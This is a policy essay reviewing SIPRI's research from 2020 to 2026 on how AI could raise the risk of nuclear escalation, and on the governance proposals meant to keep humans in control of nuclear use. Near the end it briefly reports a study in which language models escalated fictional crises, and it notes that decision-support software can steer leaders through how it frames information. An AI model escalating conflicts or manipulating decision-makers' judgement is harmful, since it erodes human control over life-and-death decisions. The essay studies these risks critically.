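In 2020 SIPRI expected armed forces to need many years, if not decades, to turn the latest advances in AI into military capabilities. Change in nuclear command has been slow. According to The News (2026), SIPRI's latest yearbook describes AI there as apparently limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

But SIPRI agreed with Rickli that AI could cause trouble before anyone deployed it. Governments decide on their nuclear forces years ahead, based on what they think their rivals will be able to do. A state that merely believes its rival will one day be able to find its missiles may start reacting now. SIPRI feared five reactions:

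1. **Joining a race for AI capabilities.** A state afraid of falling behind might lower its safety standards and field systems before they are reliable.
2. **Building or modernising nuclear weapons.** Russian experts had already discussed this as an answer to the Third Offset Strategy, the American plan from 2014 to stay ahead through advanced technology.
3. **Changing nuclear doctrine.** China or India might give up its no-first-use policy if it doubted that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate.
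4. **Raising the alert level.** Only Russia and the United States kept weapons ready to launch within minutes. If other states did the same, their leaders would have less time to recognise a false alarm.
5. **Automating retaliation.** An insecure state might copy Perimetr, or go further and remove the human from the decision.

Workshop participants doubted that fear of AI would by itself lead a state to raise its alert level, and thought this would happen only if relations were already collapsing. They also thought nuclear-armed states agreed that handing the launch decision to a machine would be morally wrong. SIPRI pointed out that no treaty prohibits doing so, and that North Korea might be tempted to threaten automatic retaliation to deter an attack on its leaders.

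The less dramatic reactions are in one way more worrying, because a government can take them without a crisis. It can add warheads or rush a software project and regard both as prudent. Its rival then has real evidence of a build-up, even if the original fear was groundless.

### Accidental escalation and the modern Petrov

Accidental escalation happens when an unplanned action pushes a conflict across a threshold, here the use of nuclear weapons. SIPRI thought AI could contribute by speeding up war. Commanders with less time to decide have more reason to automate their warning and command systems, which makes mistakes harder for people to catch.

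People supervise automated systems badly in several ways. They may trust a system too much and stop checking it, which is called automation bias. They may also trust it too little. SIPRI cites the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 despite having an advanced combat system. In the out-of-the-loop problem, people lose track of what the system is doing and may be unable to take over in an emergency. SIPRI blames this problem for two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

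At the Stockholm and New York workshops, participants discussed a modern version of the 1983 Petrov incident, in which an early-warning system that uses machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. Some participants thought automation bias would make this more dangerous than the original. Petrov distrusted his system because he knew its faults, but officers with a newer system that had performed much better might see no reason to question it.

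A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states had learned to deal with them by comparing several systems instead of launching on the basis of one. In future, the expert added, those systems would probably use different algorithms and training data.

How well this works depends on whether the systems fail independently. In an example with made-up numbers, two detectors each raise a false alarm in 1 case in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or 1 in 1,000,000. If 10 per cent of each detector's errors instead have a cause that affects both, both are wrong in about 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.0009² of cases, or roughly 1 in 10,000. The first term covers the shared errors, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide.

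A small overlap makes a joint false alarm about a hundred times more likely. If the detectors processed 1,000 ambiguous events a year, they would both wrongly report an attack about once a decade instead of once in a thousand years. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help.

The real overlap is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero, because engineers may still have to train different algorithms on similar simulations. Satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects measure different things, so a mix of sensors probably gives more protection than a mix of algorithms. Requiring two detectors to agree also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each independently misses 1 real attack in 100, the combined system will miss about 2 in 100. A government that mainly fears a disarming strike may not accept that increase.

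Other participants objected that some states lack the money or the will to build redundant systems, and repeatedly mentioned North Korea. They thought a Petrov incident there, or in India or Pakistan, was unlikely outside a deep crisis, because these countries reportedly had no early-warning systems or deployed nuclear weapons at the time. Another objection was that several complex systems may be harder to understand than one. If the systems disagree, officers may not be able to tell in time whether the cause is an attack, a malfunction or a hacker. One expert therefore wanted to keep the people who run early warning separate from those who authorise a launch.

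### Inadvertent escalation at sea and online

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts intentionally but does not foresee how its adversary will interpret the action. Unmanned vehicles make this more likely because an observer often cannot tell whether a vehicle is armed, what it is carrying or whether anyone is controlling it.

One participant described how this could happen near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base:

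1. Russian underwater sensors detect an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.
2. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert.
3. American sensors detect the change, and the United States raises its own alert level.
4. The object is in fact a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally. The ally has lost control of it and has not told the United States.

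This scenario would be harder to clear up than an ordinary misunderstanding. Russia could call Washington and get an honest denial that didn't help, because the Americans would not know what the object was either.

Participants thought it unlikely that mistaking a drone's purpose would be enough to cause nuclear use in the near term. In South Asia, armed drones were still rare, and India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing their nuclear alert levels. China's and India's no-first-use policies would also encourage restraint. An American participant thought drones would make "grey zone" conflict (military operations without a declaration of war) more likely but would not raise the risk of escalation. Losing a drone is much less serious politically than losing a crewed vehicle. For example, China seized an American underwater drone in December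 2016 and returned it about a week later, without serious damage to relations.

That case is only partly reassuring, because both sides knew what the drone was and who owned it. Larger vehicles will be harder to identify. By autumn 2025, according to Horowitz, China was testing two designs of unmanned submarine about 40 metres long. He says uncertainty about what such vehicles carry can strengthen deterrence by making adversaries more cautious. SIPRI thought the same uncertainty could cause escalation. Both effects are plausible, and a navy that values the deterrent effect has little reason to reduce the risk of escalation by explaining what its drones do.

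People can also use AI to create confusion deliberately. In SIPRI's deepfake scenario, someone fabricates evidence that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria. Since American doctrine might allow a nuclear response, the public starts discussing one. Further fakes then suggest that American nuclear forces are on high alert, and other states raise their alert levels.

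Participants replied that intelligence agencies would eventually expose the fakes, and that a convincing campaign would take data, technical skill and a motive that few groups have. Some suggested that armed groups such as Jaish-e-Mohammed might benefit from tension between India and Pakistan. Participants from those two countries were more worried than the others, because a fake would only have to convince one government.

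Later events have seriously weakened the argument that such campaigns are too difficult. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026) reports on a think-tank paper that found AI-generated disinformation had affected the short conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and that the fighting could easily have escalated. Matt Korda of SIPRI said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning the conflict into a nuclear crisis. Neither country used nuclear weapons, so the participants may still have been right that fakes are not enough. But the two governments had to manage a real conflict while fakes were circulating, which is more dangerous than a hoax in peacetime.

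### Deliberate escalation

AI could also lead a state to use nuclear weapons deliberately. In one of SIPRI's scenarios, software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence, and predicts that an adversary is preparing an attack. The government strikes first to prevent it.

Workshop participants found many flaws in the idea of training AI to predict a nuclear attack. As a Russian expert noted, nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers have no suitable training data. They could use wargames instead, but these are simpler than reality and contain the designers' assumptions about how the enemy thinks. The software might then return those assumptions as a prediction. Participants also doubted that any government would start a nuclear war because of such a prediction. It would look for confirmation from spies and other sources, and would probably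 wait for signs of an actual launch.

These objections are strong if a government simply follows the software, but weaker if the prediction only leads it to move missiles or raise its alert level as a precaution. The adversary might see those steps as preparations for an attack and respond, and its response would appear to confirm the original prediction.

Participants found it more credible that a state would use nuclear weapons because it was losing a conventional war. North Korea, for example, cannot afford to compete in AI or advanced conventional weapons, and might rely more on a growing nuclear arsenal. Alternatively, one side's AI-assisted defences might become so strong that its enemy could do serious damage only with nuclear weapons. In these scenarios, AI is only one of several possible causes of the military imbalance, and the states would already have to be in a war or a severe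 crisis.

### SIPRI's overall judgement

SIPRI found the net effect of AI on strategic stability hard to determine. It expected AI to be destabilising where the technology widened a military gap between rivals, but thought it might improve stability between rivals of similar strength by making both more confident that they could manage a crisis.

SIPRI found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons. Political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for the synthesis, Saalman likewise described AI technologies as "enablers" that were unlikely to be the trigger. AI could still increase the risk considerably. For example, the crisis near Murmansk would not begin without the lost drone, even though such a loss would not start a war between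 friendly states.

SIPRI gave no probabilities for its scenarios and did not estimate how much AI adds to the existing risk from nuclear weapons. The experts who used the word "unlikely" had no AI-related nuclear crisis to check their judgement against.

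## The 2020 recommendations and SIPRI's later work, 2020 to 2026

SIPRI's 2020 synthesis ended by recommending that governments and experts learn what AI can realistically do in nuclear forces, be more open about their military AI, work together to make AI safe, and agree on limits to its nuclear uses.

Choosing the form of an agreement was also a problem. A treaty carries the most authority, but states may need decades to negotiate one and may settle for what the least willing state accepts. A government can adopt its own rules quickly but can drop them just as quickly. SIPRI saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise. It preferred the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, as the forum, largely because the alternatives were worse. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, and its latest programme of work, from 2009, had led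 to nothing concrete.

### Safeguards for warning and launch

SIPRI took most of its practical safeguards from the Cold War false alarms and the Patriot accidents in Iraq:

- People should be the only link between early-warning systems and the systems that launch weapons, so that a false detection cannot start a launch by itself.
- Warning systems should combine different kinds of sensor and different algorithms. If engineers train the software on data, they should train a second program for the same task on a different data set.
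- Trained analysts should check what the system reports, and intelligence from human sources should confirm it. Only people should authorise a launch.
- Armed forces should test how operators behave as well as how machines perform, and teach operators what the system cannot do.
- States should keep machine learning out of nuclear command and control until somebody finds a reliable way to test it.

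Human verification is the hardest of these to achieve because it takes time. A spy may notice preparations for war over several days but cannot confirm a missile launch in the few minutes before the warheads land. A state that launches on warning will therefore struggle to follow this advice when it matters most.

SIPRI also wanted changes in nuclear posture that would give leaders more time or remove the reason to hurry. It thought Russia and the United States should take their weapons off high alert, and that all nuclear-armed states should adopt a no-first-use policy. Some workshop participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed about no first use. SIPRI conceded that neither Russia nor the United States was likely to adopt it. America's allies in Europe and East Asia opposed it, and statements from China and India had raised doubts about how long they would keep their own no-first-use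 pledges.

Since then, events have mostly moved away from what SIPRI recommended. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. In 2020 China and India reportedly stored their warheads apart from their missiles and would have needed days to prepare a strike. Both may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended a review conference without an outcome document for the third time in a row.

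Nuclear-armed states have also become more secretive. SIPRI had asked governments to publish their plans for military AI, name an official whom other countries could contact, and explain what limits they place on AI in their nuclear forces. It reasoned that no state can tell from outside whether a rival's air defences run on hand-written rules or a trained network. For the same reason, no rival can check whether a disclosure is true. Britain reaffirmed in 2025 that it would not publish the size of its arsenal, and France announced the same policy in March 2026. Governments that will not disclose even how many warheads they have are unlikely to describe the software in their command systems.

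The proposals for cooperation were more modest. States could fund joint research into ways of certifying that AI systems are safe, which all of them need. They could also develop a system for identifying friendly underwater vehicles, which would help in a case like the lost drone near Murmansk. SIPRI thought states were less likely to develop such a system.

### A ban that nobody could verify

Workshop participants generally thought it too early for an arms control agreement on AI. They also saw no way to restrict the development of military AI as a whole, since the technology has so many uses and changes so fast. But all of them were uncomfortable with using AI to automate nuclear command and control completely. They objected on moral grounds and thought it would make accidental or inadvertent nuclear war much more likely. SIPRI concluded that states might agree to prohibit it in international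 law, since they would remain free to use AI elsewhere in their armed forces.

The agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to read a command system's code to make sure it had no automatic mode, and a nuclear-armed state is very unlikely to let them. Even if it did, its engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. SIPRI suggested that the agreement might have to do without verification, like the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

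A ban might still be worth having. No government has said it wants a fully automated system, so governments would give up little by signing. A ban would also make it harder for a frightened government to announce such a system later as a deterrent. SIPRI also mentioned framing the rule as a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control over the launch decision. Governments have since adopted this version, but only as a political commitment.

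### The promises of human control

SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from March 2025 by Fei Su, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Wilfred Wan, surveys what states had agreed by then. The main commitments, with one later addition, are these:

| Date | Document | Nuclear-armed states behind it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper at the UN | China | "Relevant weapon systems" |
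| July 2022 | Working paper for the NPT review conference | Britain, France, United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action of the REAIM summit on military AI | Britain, France, Pakistan, United States | The same as in 2022 |
| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
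| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | China | "Relevant weapons systems" |

The 2022 wording covers actions that inform a decision, so read literally it applies to early warning and intelligence analysis as well as to the launch order. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement mentions only the decision. If a president ordered a launch after reading a software-written summary of an attack that software had detected, that would satisfy the 2024 statement but arguably break the 2022 promise. Borrie had warned of this danger in 2019.

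By June 2025, SIPRI counted five of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised human control. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position. Russia was reportedly reluctant to join a statement by the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, though its missile forces commander, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That wording does not rule out doing so later.

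Some resistance to promising human control over nuclear use came from countries without nuclear weapons. The United States included the promise in its February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, but removed it before opening the declaration for endorsement that November. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that officials from non-nuclear states feared the promise would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the version without it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in general, based on the outcome of the REAIM summit.

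China's position is the hardest to interpret. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the 2025 white paper returned to the vague wording of 2021 only a year after Xi had spoken specifically about nuclear weapons. She takes this as a sign that China's posture may be changing. That is possible, but the white paper's sentence was about military AI generally, and "all relevant weapons systems" could include nuclear ones. The change in wording is weak evidence of a policy change, though China could easily have repeated the 2024 promise and chose not to.

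India has said even less. Saalman writes that Indian envoys to the UN firmly refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, although the interviews she cites date from 2018. American policy is better documented but could also change. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop", and the Trump administration issued no new public review in 2025.

### What human control requires

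In most of its newer research, SIPRI tries to work out what these promises would mean in practice. Chernavskikh wrote a background paper in September 2024 on the potential and practical limits of AI in nuclear forces, and three more papers followed in 2025.

The March 2025 paper explains well why "human in the loop" became the standard formula. The formula addresses the risk that somebody uses nuclear weapons by mistake, and nuclear-armed states can accept it without changing their weapons or strategies. SIPRI wanted to go further in two stages. First, all nine nuclear-armed states would commit to human control. They would then identify the nuclear-related systems in which AI worries them most and agree on a specific limit for each. Diplomats would not have to define AI, a task that has slowed other negotiations. Verification would still be a problem, because adding AI to a weapon may not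 change anything an observer can see.

Su and colleagues then compared official statements, policy documents and scholarship to find out what each state means by human control. They found that no state had fully explained which actions a person must perform. The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones, on the grounds that nobody can supervise a guided weapon all the way to its target. The two standards are hard to reconcile for aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

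A 2024 report from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons offers a more precise standard. It says that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement, restrict the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and switch the system off. States have not agreed to apply this list to nuclear weapons, but it shows what the simpler promises leave out.

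During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which reportedly had AI-based guidance, at targets that included an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a political interest in making India look reckless, but flight times between the two countries are very short. An officer in that position has full authority over the decision but lacks the information and time to make it well. AI could supply an assessment faster, and Su and colleagues think Pakistan has a strong incentive to use it. The officer would then have no time to question the assessment.

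Any serious definition of human control has to include time to decide. The American, British and French working paper of 2022 comes closest, since it separately promises procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options. India and Pakistan cannot simply adopt such a rule, because geography determines much of the time their leaders would have. They would need to keep certain missiles away from the border, or agree not to strike near each other's command centres.

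### Limits that outsiders could observe

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a first goal. The 2020 proposal concerned the launch decision, while this ban would cover vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons autonomously, such as Russia's planned Poseidon drone. Experts think no such system is in operation yet.

A ban on vehicles is somewhat easier to check, because an inspector can see whether an aircraft has a cockpit. But if it has none, the inspector cannot see whether a remote operator or a program is flying it, and cannot know what any aircraft will carry in a war. The researchers therefore suggest that the ban might have to include every autonomous vehicle capable of carrying nuclear weapons, even those their owners call conventional. This would make the ban much stronger but also much less popular. The United States has already flown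 a modified F-16 with an AI pilot, and some versions of the F-16 can carry nuclear bombs.

Rules of behaviour look more practical, because a navy can see whether a drone keeps its distance without knowing anything about its code. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and the researchers suggest something similar for uncrewed vehicles. They also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which a navy could use to complain if a drone came too close. They think these hotlines would be particularly useful for India and Pakistan.

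Members of the US Congress have proposed a domestic alternative in bills introduced in both chambers in 2023, which would bar the government from spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". A national law would not require foreign inspectors or Russian consent, but it would bind only the United States, and nobody has managed to define "meaningful human control". Two critics whom Su and colleagues cite, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, say that promises of human control without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety", an objection that also applies to the bills.

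### AI outside the nuclear forces

Even a perfect rule for nuclear command would leave much of the risk from AI unaddressed. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines how AI could lead to nuclear war without being part of any nuclear system. It draws on existing studies and concentrates on two uses: decision-support systems and autonomous conventional weapons that can attack nuclear forces.

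Decision-support systems may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect such software to be good at predictions that rest on physics, such as where a missile will land, and much worse at judging what an enemy leader intends, which deterrence depends on heavily. They also argue that a system can influence leaders without recommending anything, through how it words or arranges information. Leaders then keep their authority but lose some of their ability to form an independent view.

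Part of their evidence is a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which language models tended to escalate fictional crises. The study is a reason for caution, but it has limits. The models it tested are now old, and playing a government in a game is a different task from summarising reports for a general. The study is stronger evidence that armed forces need to test each model before using it than it is of how current models would behave.

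The danger from autonomous weapons is less speculative. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used AI-enabled drones to damage Russian bomber bases and early-warning radars, which are parts of a nuclear deterrent. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not responded to the Ukrainian attacks with nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because its arsenal is large and varied enough to absorb the losses. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect big arsenals to remain fairly secure and worry more about small ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. A similar attack could threaten a much larger share of these countries' ability to retaliate.

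The two researchers suggest requiring several people to approve each critical step before nuclear use. This would help most where one leader can order a launch alone, as in the United States, Russia and France. It would also slow retaliation, which those governments have so far been unwilling to accept.

### How the 2020 expectations held up

In 2020 SIPRI wrote mainly about machine learning that recognises patterns and vehicles that steer themselves. It expected military use to be years or decades away, but outside the nuclear forces that use came much sooner. Besides Ukraine's drones, the March 2025 paper mentions a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support that the Chinese military built in 2024 by adapting a public language model from the American company Meta. According to Saalman, the US Department of Defense announced pilot projects in December 2024 for 15 uses of generative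 AI, including command and control.

The technology also became more general than the systems the 2020 safeguards were designed for. Engineers can test a missile-detection program against a defined task, but they can't do this for a language model that may answer almost any question an officer asks. The rule about training redundant systems on different data also becomes harder to follow, because several decision-support tools may build on the same general-purpose model and share its errors. An updated rule would have to require different underlying models, but few companies make the best ones.

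SIPRI's expectation of slow adoption has held up better inside the nuclear forces. Saalman searched official, technical, media and industry reports for uses of AI in the nuclear and related systems of China, India and the United States. The American examples include drones that inspect the surface of B-52 bombers and simulations that help maintain the warhead stockpile. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at US national laboratories would use its models, including for work on nuclear weapons security. These are support tasks, and SIPRI's 2026 yearbook gives a similar picture. Su and colleagues also found no direct link between AI and the new early-warning systems that would let more countries launch on warning.

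Saalman hopes that comparing these documented functions will give the three governments something concrete to discuss. That seems sensible, although the functions described in trade magazines are probably the least sensitive. The people who run nuclear forces want to use AI more. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and needed data scientists to help bring AI into its nuclear systems. He also promised to keep a human in the loop.
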